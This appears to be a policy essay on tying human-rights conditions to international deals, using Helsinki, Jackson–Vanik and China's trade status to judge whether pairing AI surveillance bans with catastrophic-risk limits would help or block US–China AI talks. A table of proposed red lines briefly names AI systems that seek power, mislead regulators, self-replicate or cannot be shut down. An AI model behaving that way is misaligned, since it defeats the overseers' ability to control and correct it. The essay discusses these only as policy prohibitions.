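Lowering a tariff may anger an industry, but letting critics publish or unhappy citizens leave may make it easier for opponents to remove a government from power. Leaders may therefore refuse a deal that might benefit their country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in power is worth 100 to them and a trade deal would add 10, but only if they remain in office. If the human-rights concession in the deal creates a 5 per cent risk of losing power, accepting is worth 104.5 on average (95 per cent of 110), so they accept. If the risk is 10 per cent, accepting is worth only 99, so they refuse. Doubling the trade benefit would persuade them to run a 10 per cent risk but not a 17 per cent one.

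The people who benefit from a human rights concession usually have no seat at the talks. If Moscow lets a dentist leave Kyiv, the American government that asked for his visa gains little beyond the approval of voters who cared about him. That government may be tempted to trade the demand for something more of its own citizens want, and the other side can wait for that to happen. Enforcement is awkward for the same reason, since cutting off trade to punish repression hurts a government's own exporters, while any benefit goes to foreigners.

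Both sides may also think compromise is wrong, however good the terms. A human-rights campaigner, for example, can hardly propose halving the number of people a government tortures. Leaders on the other side may see any foreign condition on policing or emigration as an insult to their sovereignty, even if they would have made the same change on their own.

### When money makes an offer worse

Psychologists use the terms "protected values" and "sacred values" for things that people refuse to trade for any material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people with such values respond to peace offers. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical deals that required a painful compromise.

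All the participants opposed the compromises, but some said that no benefit to their people could ever justify one. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. They made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one of the student experiments, the basic version created two states and required Palestinians to recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel. In the second version, Israel would also pay $1 billion a year for ten years. In the third, Israel would not pay, but would recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them.

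The money made the other participants less hostile to the deal, as bargaining theory would predict, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. A symbolic concession by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. It cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students by about half, and the odds of strong support for violence among the settlers by three-quarters. Participants did not think these gestures made a deal more likely to work in practice, so the gestures apparently mattered to them for their own sake.

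The participants were answering a survey and didn't have to live with the deals. They were also members of the public in a violent conflict, and a head of government may be more willing to bargain. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders, and they suggest that changing how negotiators frame an issue can sometimes overcome this kind of resistance.

A protected value need not be religious. In an extract in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports the same backfire over Iran's claimed right to nuclear capability. Leaders might feel similarly about control over their own police, or about AI surveillance, but they might also claim a principle to hold out for a better offer. One test is whether they soften when offered more.

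### Helsinki: borders in exchange for a promise

The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since the 1950s, mainly to win acceptance of the borders drawn after the Second World War. When the conference began in 1973, West European governments pushed hardest to add human rights and freer contact between East and West. Kissinger was much less interested in either.

The negotiators sorted their subjects into "baskets". The first covered security and principles for relations between states. The second covered trade, science, technology and the environment, and the third covered family reunification, travel, information and culture. A final part provided for follow-up meetings. Negotiators could work on each basket separately, but all 35 governments had to agree to the whole text, so any one could block it.

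The main exchange was within the first basket, which included both the inviolability of frontiers and respect for human rights. According to Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, Eastern leaders accepted a long list of rights because they were pleased that the West had finally accepted their frontiers. They also got a principle of non-intervention in internal affairs, which they could cite in response to complaints about human rights.

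Late in the talks, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, described a breakfast with Kissinger in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1974). Kissinger told him that the American and French presidents were ready to finish the third basket quickly if Moscow made "at least a small gesture towards the position of the West". He said they would accept any wording on peaceful changes to borders that the Soviet Union and West Germany agreed on. West Germany cared about this wording because it hoped to reunite with East Germany one day.

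Leaders signed the Final Act, a political statement with no legal force, on 1 August 1975. In the *Final Act* (1975), the signatories still declared their "determination to act" and stressed the document's high political significance. Some Politburo members had nevertheless worried about the human-rights language. Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house.

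Gromyko was right at first. The Final Act required each government to publish the text, and citizens across Eastern Europe began to petition for the rights in it. The Center for History and New Media links these petitions to a wider dissident movement that included Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia. In Moscow, the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in 1976 to report violations. The police arrested him the next year, and by 1982 the few members who were still free had disbanded it.

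The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the promises nevertheless helped to end communist rule, because they gave dissidents allies abroad and a standard to cite. Follow-up meetings also gave Western governments regular occasions to raise individual cases. This influence is hard to separate from that of economic decline and Gorbachev's reforms, which came a decade after the signing. But if Thomas is right, the Soviet leaders badly underestimated what they were conceding. A government that has studied their experience may refuse a similar text today, even one with no legal force.

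### Jackson–Vanik: a condition written into law

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging citizens who wanted to emigrate for their higher education. The fee could reach the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars, and in practice it fell mainly on Jews. That October the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that would have given the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation status, meaning its goods would face the same US tariffs as those of most other countries. Congress had to approve the change, and Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed making it depend on free emigration.

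As enacted, the Jackson-Vanik amendment barred a communist country without normal tariff status from obtaining it, or American government credits, if the country denied its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal fee to leave (Pregelj, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, 2005). The president could waive the condition for a year at a time if he had received assurances that the country's practices would lead substantially to free emigration.

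President Ford could have vetoed the trade bill, but he needed it to take part in the Tokyo Round. Kissinger therefore had to bargain with Jackson as well as with Moscow. *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson, 1974) contains the letters Kissinger and Jackson exchanged. Kissinger wrote that the administration had received assurances that Moscow would not punish or unreasonably obstruct people who applied to emigrate. He assumed that emigration would rise from its 1973 level to match the number of applicants. Jackson replied that he would treat 60,000 visas a year as the minimum sign of compliance, over 70 per cent more than the number of people who had left in 1973.

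Jackson released the letters on 18 October 1974. Eight days later Gromyko gave Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had made any such promises and calling emigration an entirely internal matter. Kissinger kept this letter secret. In December he told senators that they would have to take the understanding on faith, because Moscow would repudiate any claim of a specific agreement, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. Moscow published Gromyko's letter on 18 December. Jackson's version of the bargain was within Congress's win-set but apparently not Moscow's.

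Congress passed the bill anyway. In January 1975 the Soviet government announced it could not accept trade on these terms, and the 1972 agreement never took effect.

The emigration condition may not have been the only reason for the break. At the breakfast with Kissinger on the day Moscow published the letter, Dobrynin objected to interference in Soviet affairs but also complained at length about a separate bill that capped new American credits at $300 million over four years. He called $75 million a year next to nothing for two such large countries. Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. More than 100 Soviet Jews signed a letter blaming the credit limit, not the amendment, for the break, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due...* Jackson blamed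 the credit limit too, though he had an obvious interest in doing so.

On this account, Congress had demanded more from Moscow and offered less in return at about the same time. Either change alone might have made Moscow refuse.

### Did the amendment help people leave?

The figures below come from Tolts (2021), in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*, and combine his counts for the main destinations. They include relatives who were not Jewish.

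| Year | Emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,100 | |
| 1972 | 31,700 | Education fee; trade agreement signed |
| 1973 | 34,800 | House of Representatives passes the amendment in December |
| 1974 | 20,600 | Kissinger–Jackson letters |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Amendment in force; Moscow rejects the trade terms |
| 1979 | 51,400 | Second strategic arms treaty signed |
| 1986 | 900 | |
| 1987 | 8,200 | INF Treaty signed |
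| 1990 | 200,200 | First American waiver for the Soviet Union, in December |

Emigration fell after 1973, which critics cite against the amendment, but about two-thirds of the fall came in 1974, before the amendment became law. Moscow may have been reacting to the House vote, or fewer people may have wanted to move to Israel after the war of October 1973. Gromyko claimed in his letter that applications were falling, but he had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

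Defenders of the amendment can point out that the Soviet Union stopped charging the education fee within months of introducing it, while the amendment was still a proposal. The amendment may have achieved more before Congress passed it, when Moscow could still hope to avoid it. Defenders also note that emigration rose whenever Moscow wanted trade benefits, as in the late 1970s and again under Gorbachev.

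But Moscow also wanted an arms treaty in 1979, and emigration collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December of that year ruined relations with Washington. Emigration began to rise under Gorbachev more than three years before the first waiver, during a much broader relaxation of Soviet controls. Tolts links the 1990–91 peak to the severe crisis that preceded the end of the Soviet Union. The figures are consistent with emigration rising and falling with US–Soviet relations in general, with the amendment as one influence among several.

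Other communist governments accepted the same condition. Romania obtained a waiver in April 1975, three months after Moscow's refusal, and Hungary in 1978. So the wording of the demand cannot by itself explain the Soviet refusal. Romania was a smaller country trying to show some independence from Moscow, and it presumably valued American trade more than Moscow did. Even so, it gave up its trade status in 1988 rather than continue to meet the condition.

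### China: a deadline that Washington could not keep

China had held a waiver since 1979, and free emigration was an easy condition to meet. When President Carter raised the subject that year, Deng Xiaoping reportedly asked him how many million Chinese he would like. The killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 led members of Congress to ask for much more than free emigration. The House voted in 1990, 1991 and 1992 to cancel China's waiver, but the Senate never did. In 1992 Congress passed two bills that would have attached new conditions to China's trade status. President George H. W. Bush vetoed both, and the Senate upheld his vetoes.

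Bill Clinton had attacked Bush's policy during the 1992 election campaign. In May 1993 he renewed China's status for a year and issued an executive order with conditions for the next renewal. Two were mandatory. Renewal had to promote free emigration substantially, and China had to comply with a 1992 agreement on keeping goods made by prisoners out of the American market. The order also required "overall significant progress" in five areas:

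- taking steps to observe the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
- releasing and accounting for people imprisoned for the peaceful expression of their beliefs
- treating prisoners humanely, for example by letting international organisations visit them
- protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage
- allowing foreign radio and television broadcasts into the country.

China signed none of this, and the order bound only Clinton's own administration, so he could change it without anyone else's approval. The order also offered China nothing new, since complying would only keep its existing tariffs for another year. Clinton was using the threat to try to lower China's no-deal value.

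Carrying out the threat would have raised tariffs on Chinese exports worth over $30 billion a year. It would also have hurt American importers, and American exporters expected China to retaliate. Companies lobbied hard against it, and economic officials argued publicly with the State Department. Chinese leaders could therefore see that Clinton might back down. In March 1994, Chinese police detained several dissidents around the time of a visit by the secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Premier Li Peng told Christopher that China would never accept the American concept of human rights.

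Beijing did make some quieter concessions that did not require it to concede any general principle. It resolved emigration cases, agreed to further steps on prison labour, and released two prominent prisoners from the 1989 protests, Wang Juntao and Chen Ziming, in the last weeks before the deadline.

On 26 May 1994 Clinton announced that China had met the two mandatory conditions but had not made significant overall progress in the other areas. He renewed its trade status anyway and ended the link between trade and human rights, except for the original condition on emigration. He argued that the link had been useful but had reached its limit, and that more contact would do more for human rights than isolation. He also cited China's importance to security in Asia, including the effort to keep nuclear weapons out of Korea, and the more than 150,000 American jobs that depended on exports to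 China. His only new trade penalty was a ban on imports of Chinese weapons and ammunition.

A narrower threat might have been easier to believe. Clinton's advisers had considered raising tariffs only on goods from state-owned companies, which would have cost the United States less. But it is often hard to tell which goods come from such companies, and Chinese leaders might have refused a smaller penalty just as firmly.

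### Trade agreements with enforceable clauses

In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton looked for a general pattern across 177 countries from 1972 to 2002. She separated trade agreements with "hard" human-rights standards, which made benefits conditional on conduct, from those with "soft" standards, which only declared principles. The European Union's agreements with many African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, for example, allowed it to suspend benefits after serious violations.

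She measured repression with an index of political killings, torture, disappearances and imprisonment for political views. Countries in agreements with hard standards tended to be less repressive afterwards, even when she controlled for factors such as income, democracy and earlier repression. Soft standards made no clear difference. The improvements she found were mostly modest, and she did not claim that hard standards turned dictatorships into democracies.

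But governments choose which agreements to join. One that already plans to reduce repression has little to fear from an enforceable clause, while one that relies on torture will try to avoid it. Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt re-examined the question in 2013 by matching countries, as Poast had matched alliance negotiations, and found that hard standards no longer had a significant effect. Their method has the same limits as his, so the result doesn't prove that the clauses are useless. But it makes Hafner-Burton's finding risky to cite as evidence that an enforceable clause would change an unwilling government's behavior.

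Few of the governments in these agreements had nearly as much bargaining power as the Soviet Union or China. The European Union has suspended benefits mainly for poor countries that depended on its aid, often after a coup.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Helsinki | Jackson–Vanik | China's trade status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who added human rights | Mainly West European governments | Congress | Congress, then Clinton |
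| What the other side would get | Acceptance of its borders | Normal tariffs and limited credits | Another year of existing tariffs |
| How binding the terms were | Political statement by all parties | American law | American executive order |
| Who could stop the deal | Any of 35 governments | Congress, the president or Moscow | The president or Beijing |
| What followed | Signature, then years of repression and protest | Moscow refused the trade agreement | Clinton dropped the conditions |

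The two Soviet cases make the most useful comparison because the same leaders refused the trade package in January 1975 and signed the Helsinki Final Act in August. They were therefore willing to accept some texts that mentioned their treatment of their own citizens. Helsinki offered them something they had sought for two decades, whereas the trade package had lost much of its value by the time Congress finished with it. This supports the ordinary bargaining explanation that a government will accept an unwelcome issue if the rest of the package is good enough.

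The commitments also differed in form. At Helsinki every government made the same promises, and none had to report to a foreign legislature. Under Jackson–Vanik, an American president would judge Soviet conduct every year, and a senator had named a target of 60,000 visas. Soviet leaders may have cared as much about this difference as about the reward. They had let almost 35,000 people leave in 1973 without acknowledging any duty to do so, which suggests that much of their objection was to being seen to obey.

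Public ultimatums worked poorly in both trade cases. They made it humiliating for the other government to comply, and in 1994 one also embarrassed the government that had issued it. But Romania and Hungary accepted Jackson–Vanik's public terms, and the threat of the amendment may have helped to end the education fee. Publicity seems to have done more damage before agreement than after it. It gave the Helsinki promises much of their later force, since dissidents could not have cited a secret understanding.

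Three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Helsinki combined a better reward, a weaker legal form and less confrontational diplomacy, so any one of them could explain the signature. The cases are also famous because they were public and dramatic. Private deals in which a government released prisoners in return for a loan or a state visit would better test whether secrecy helps, but the governments involved had good reasons to leave no record of them.

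## What has been tied to what in AI talks with China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in 2024 and began a new series in 2026. In public, both governments have discussed AI safety alongside trade, chip exports and China's standing in rule-making, but they have said almost nothing about surveillance. Surveillance bans and catastrophic-risk limits appear together mainly in documents that don't bind either government.

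### Two lists of red lines

In AI policy, a red line is an outright prohibition on an AI behaviour or use. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. The call does not specify any, but its website gives examples. Eighteen months before the call, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing drew up a shorter list, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

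| Subject of the prohibition | Global Call examples | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes |
| Self-replication or self-improvement without human approval | Yes | Yes |
| Serious cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems that seek power or mislead their regulators | No | Yes |
| AI systems that nobody can shut down | Yes | No |
| AI control of nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
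| Killing without meaningful human control | Yes | No |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Yes | No |
| Impersonation, mass persuasion and harm to children | Yes | No |

Nothing on the Beijing scientists' list concerns how a government treats its own citizens, but they called the list non-exhaustive, so they did not reject a surveillance ban. They also proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether an international audit found that its AI rules met international standards. This would be participation linkage, because outsiders would lose trade.

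The Global Call has Chinese supporters, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI company Z.ai. Their support doesn't mean they accept a surveillance ban, because the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line and warns that its website may not reflect every signatory's views.

The campaign's meetings suggest that surveillance attracts less agreement than the other examples. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They don't name China among the participating governments, so Chinese objections probably don't explain why surveillance is not on the list.

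In 2021, China and the other 192 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI. According to the campaign, it explicitly calls for prohibiting AI social scoring and mass surveillance.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI development.

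"Misuse" could have included surveillance, but the White House didn't define the term. Neither government publicly made its complaint a condition for further talks, though the two countries held no second round before Biden left office.

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, blamed China for the lack of progress. In WVIA's interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, he said the Americans took the task seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Center was one of the negotiators, so his account is not neutral.

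The official accounts suggest a less damning explanation. The United States wanted to discuss risks, and China wanted relief from technology restrictions. Different priorities can make a trade possible, but American officials had said before the meeting that their technology policies were not up for negotiation. China therefore had little prospect of winning that relief in return for cooperating on risks.

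Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The understanding set up no inspections and probably required neither country to change its plans.

In Lima, Xi also listed four "red lines" that he said the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. He was therefore willing to accept a limit on military AI at the same meeting where he warned the United States to stay out of China's domestic politics.

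### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on President Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing covers aircraft, soybeans, rare earths and Iran, but not AI. But the Global Call's website reports that the US and Chinese leaders discussed the need for AI guardrails, and Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into the countries' strategic dialogue. The fact sheet is therefore not a reliable record of everything the leaders discussed.

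According to Liu (2026) in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the governments also used their accounts for different purposes, Washington to advertise deals and Beijing to advertise a doctrine.

The new series of AI talks began in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called the September meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led both the AI and the trade discussions.

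After Xi then travelled to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements are worded almost identically, but Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a reprint of the White House fact sheet, adds that the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls it AI throughout and mentions no agreement on the name.

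Neither document covers surveillance or chip exports. The Chinese list places the AI dialogue between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta, and it also includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Listing these items together does not make them a package deal, and neither document makes either the AI dialogue or the tariff cuts conditional on the other.

Even so, using the same negotiators and meetings for AI and trade could make it easier to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other. It could also let a trade dispute disrupt the AI dialogue. The countries' current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, they might stop holding the meetings where they discuss AI.

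It was also unclear which incidents would qualify for the incident channel or what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

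The most specific result came from a television interview. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The public descriptions differ in scope:

| Speaker | Form | What he said |
|---|---|---|
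| Xi | Summary by the state news agency Xinhua | The countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Bessent | Television interview | Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous in major military actions |
| Trump | Press conference | The two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" |

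Xi's words, as reported by Global Times (2026), do not mention the military. Bessent's description contains two different standards, one requiring human involvement in "any" military decision and the other covering only "major" actions. The first would cover a small drone choosing a target, while the second might not. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

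Trump's remark about guardrails, reported in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), adds little detail. In Shenzhen he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", although he had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. China would therefore have good reason to doubt how much regulation he would accept.

The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November and was being prepared within the trade mechanism, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

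### China's conditions

The clearest precondition came from Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天), an unofficial social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. On 30 August, it wrote that "substantive" talks could take place only after the United States proved that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also called for all participants to decide jointly what counted as a real security threat and what was only technological competition, as reported in Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

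The account's posts often reflect official thinking but are not government statements. The first dialogue took place about three weeks later, with no public sign that Washington had supplied the proof. The condition may have been an opening demand, or Beijing may not have considered the September talks substantive.

In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the same account, 玉渊谭天, later described three possible subjects for the November session. One was a shared system for classifying risks, including a definition of "major risk". Another was rules for reporting incidents, covering deadlines, what information to share and how to respond if a government failed to report. The account also wanted full Chinese participation in AI discussions and a voice for more countries. The agenda it described did not include surveillance.

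China has demanded a full part in rule-making more consistently than it has pressed the August precondition. The central point of *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) is that Beijing wants an equal seat when governments set AI standards. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. According to Lim, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance.

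China has also tried to establish equal standing in the wider relationship. In May the White House described the relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments were using "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times article from a supplement produced by Chinese state media, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that respect included accepting each country's choice of social system and that reciprocity meant neither country stood above the other.

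The United States has not publicly endorsed Wang's definitions, but China could cite them against a surveillance ban, much as Soviet leaders could cite the Helsinki principle of non-intervention. In November, Wang again called for more cooperation on AI and opposed politicising it or treating too much of it as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

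### Chips as a grievance and a possible concession

China objected to technology restrictions before the Geneva talks. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, called for cooperation on AI risks and also opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains. But it did not make Chinese safety commitments conditional on American exports.

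Events around the Shenzhen summit suggest that China still keeps AI safety talks partly separate from chip restrictions. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI safety. If ending chip restrictions had been a firm condition for talks, he would presumably have cancelled the meeting or refused to discuss AI.

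Washington has also kept chip restrictions separate from AI safety, at least in public. Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. In the same interview, he said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. No public account of the summits describes an American offer to relax chip restrictions in return for Chinese safety commitments.

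Such an offer might be worth less to China than it appears. Bessent noted that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own. Chinese commentators argue that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). But both sides have reasons to play down the value of American chips. Bessent was defending the restrictions, and commentators who want them lifted would like Washington to think they don't work. Weak demand for the H200 also doesn't show that China would turn down better chips.

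Xi has asked for other economic concessions. At the White House in September, he said he hoped the United States would treat Chinese companies fairly, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He also said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he did not make one conditional on the other.

### The public silence on surveillance

News coverage can make surveillance look more prominent in the talks than the official record does. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a report from the news agency AFP, calls military use and mass surveillance "potential flashpoints" for the two countries. This is the reporter's assessment and is not attributed to either government. An AI-generated summary above the article lists surveillance among the subjects of the talks, but the article does not support that.

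Surveillance is also absent from Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting, as Global Times reports it, and from the published accounts of Bessent's remarks. The American complaint in 2024 about Chinese "misuse" is still the closest any of these government accounts comes to the subject.

Negotiators may still have discussed it in private. Governments have reasons to keep such talks quiet, especially if they hope for a concession the other side would find humiliating to make in public. The May fact sheet left out AI even though the leaders apparently discussed it, so a narrower and more sensitive subject could easily go unreported.

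The US government may also have had its own reasons not to raise surveillance. According to the Global Call's website, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. A government that objected to such restrictions in its own contracts might be reluctant to propose similar ones in a treaty.

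## Would pairing surveillance bans with catastrophic-risk limits help or block a deal?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly put surveillance on the agenda of their AI talks, so a ban would have to be added. Opponents of adding one expect that China would then refuse catastrophic-risk limits it might otherwise have accepted. Supporters can reply that without a ban, the limits may never win approval in the United States. Each argument needs three premises, some of which have much better evidence than others.

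### The case that a ban would block the deal

Suppose that China would lose more from a binding surveillance ban than it would gain from catastrophic-risk limits, that the United States could offer nothing to make up the difference, and that the ban's supporters would accept the limits without it. Adding the ban would then block an available deal and gain nothing.

The human-rights researcher Yaqiu Wang gives a good reason to think a surveillance ban would be a major concession for China. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), Wang argues that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by "AI safety". On that definition, surveillance is a safety measure, and Chinese officials would see a ban as reducing safety. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that people "with ulterior motives" could use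 AI to threaten the country's political and ideological security (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

Wang also describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who had criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway. When she later warned about big-data surveillance and a planned national cyber-identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Since the government censors a professor's criticism of these systems, it is unlikely to let a foreign government prohibit them.

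It is harder to tell how much China would gain from the limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, collects encouraging statements by Chinese officials in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one, an official says humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But such statements are easy to make. Over the past year, only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any of their releases, according to figures quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.

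Policy documents written for domestic readers may be more revealing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies. It found moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities in general, and quite strong overlap on AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Privacy was the only major risk on which it rated the overlap as weak.

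The comparison uses documents collected in April 2024, so both countries' views may have changed. Privacy also differs from surveillance, because a state can protect people's data from companies while collecting it for itself. Still, the comparison supports the view that China would find catastrophic-risk limits easier to accept than a surveillance ban.

How much Beijing would have to give up depends on what the ban covers. Wang notes that Beijing can act quickly against AI products it considers socially harmful, such as chatbots designed to create emotional dependency, so it might accept a ban on social scoring by private companies without giving up much. A ban that covers the police and security services, which is the kind most campaigners want, is much more likely to require a major concession.

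### What could Washington offer in return?

Better access to American chips is the obvious side payment, but the recent evidence is mixed on how much China values it. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Imran Khalid (2026) reports in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that Beijing then told customs officers not to admit the chips and told Chinese companies to hold their orders, and he concludes that China will not trade away its goal of technological self-sufficiency.

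Yet when Washington announced new chip restrictions in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that stopping the spiral of export controls was "very important for China", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Both reactions make sense if Beijing cares more about preventing further restrictions than about buying H200s, which aren't Nvidia's best chips. China might therefore value a promise of no new controls more than permission to buy them.

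Congress might object to either. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over chip exports when Xi visited Washington, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Some advocates of cooperation on AI safety also want to keep the export restrictions. Amodei called for both in the same September essay.

Thorbecke opposes package deals of any kind. She argues that governments should not exchange tariff truces or chip access for promises about cross-border risks, and should keep AI safety talks separate from their economic rivalry. Chinese officials already suspect that "AI safety" is another name for holding China back, and she thinks the talks should aim to persuade them otherwise. She doesn't discuss a surveillance ban, but her argument seems to apply even more strongly to one, because Beijing could see it as an attack on its political system as well as its industry.

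However, Thorbecke wants something less ambitious than binding limits. She wants each government to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding. Neither side would have to give up much for that, so neither would need a side payment. They might need one to accept limits that required inspections or stopped a profitable line of research.

The United States could also offer China standing. China wants an equal part in writing AI rules, and in July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. American recognition of that body would involve no chips, and the survey experiments on protected values suggest that a symbolic concession can sometimes succeed where a material one causes offence. Recognition might therefore persuade China to accept limits on its police, although nobody has shown that it would be enough.

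### Would supporters of a ban accept limits without one?

Some American senators seem willing to negotiate with China on advanced AI. In September 2026, Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues called on Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The 17 Democrats also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The IANS report mentions no condition about surveillance.

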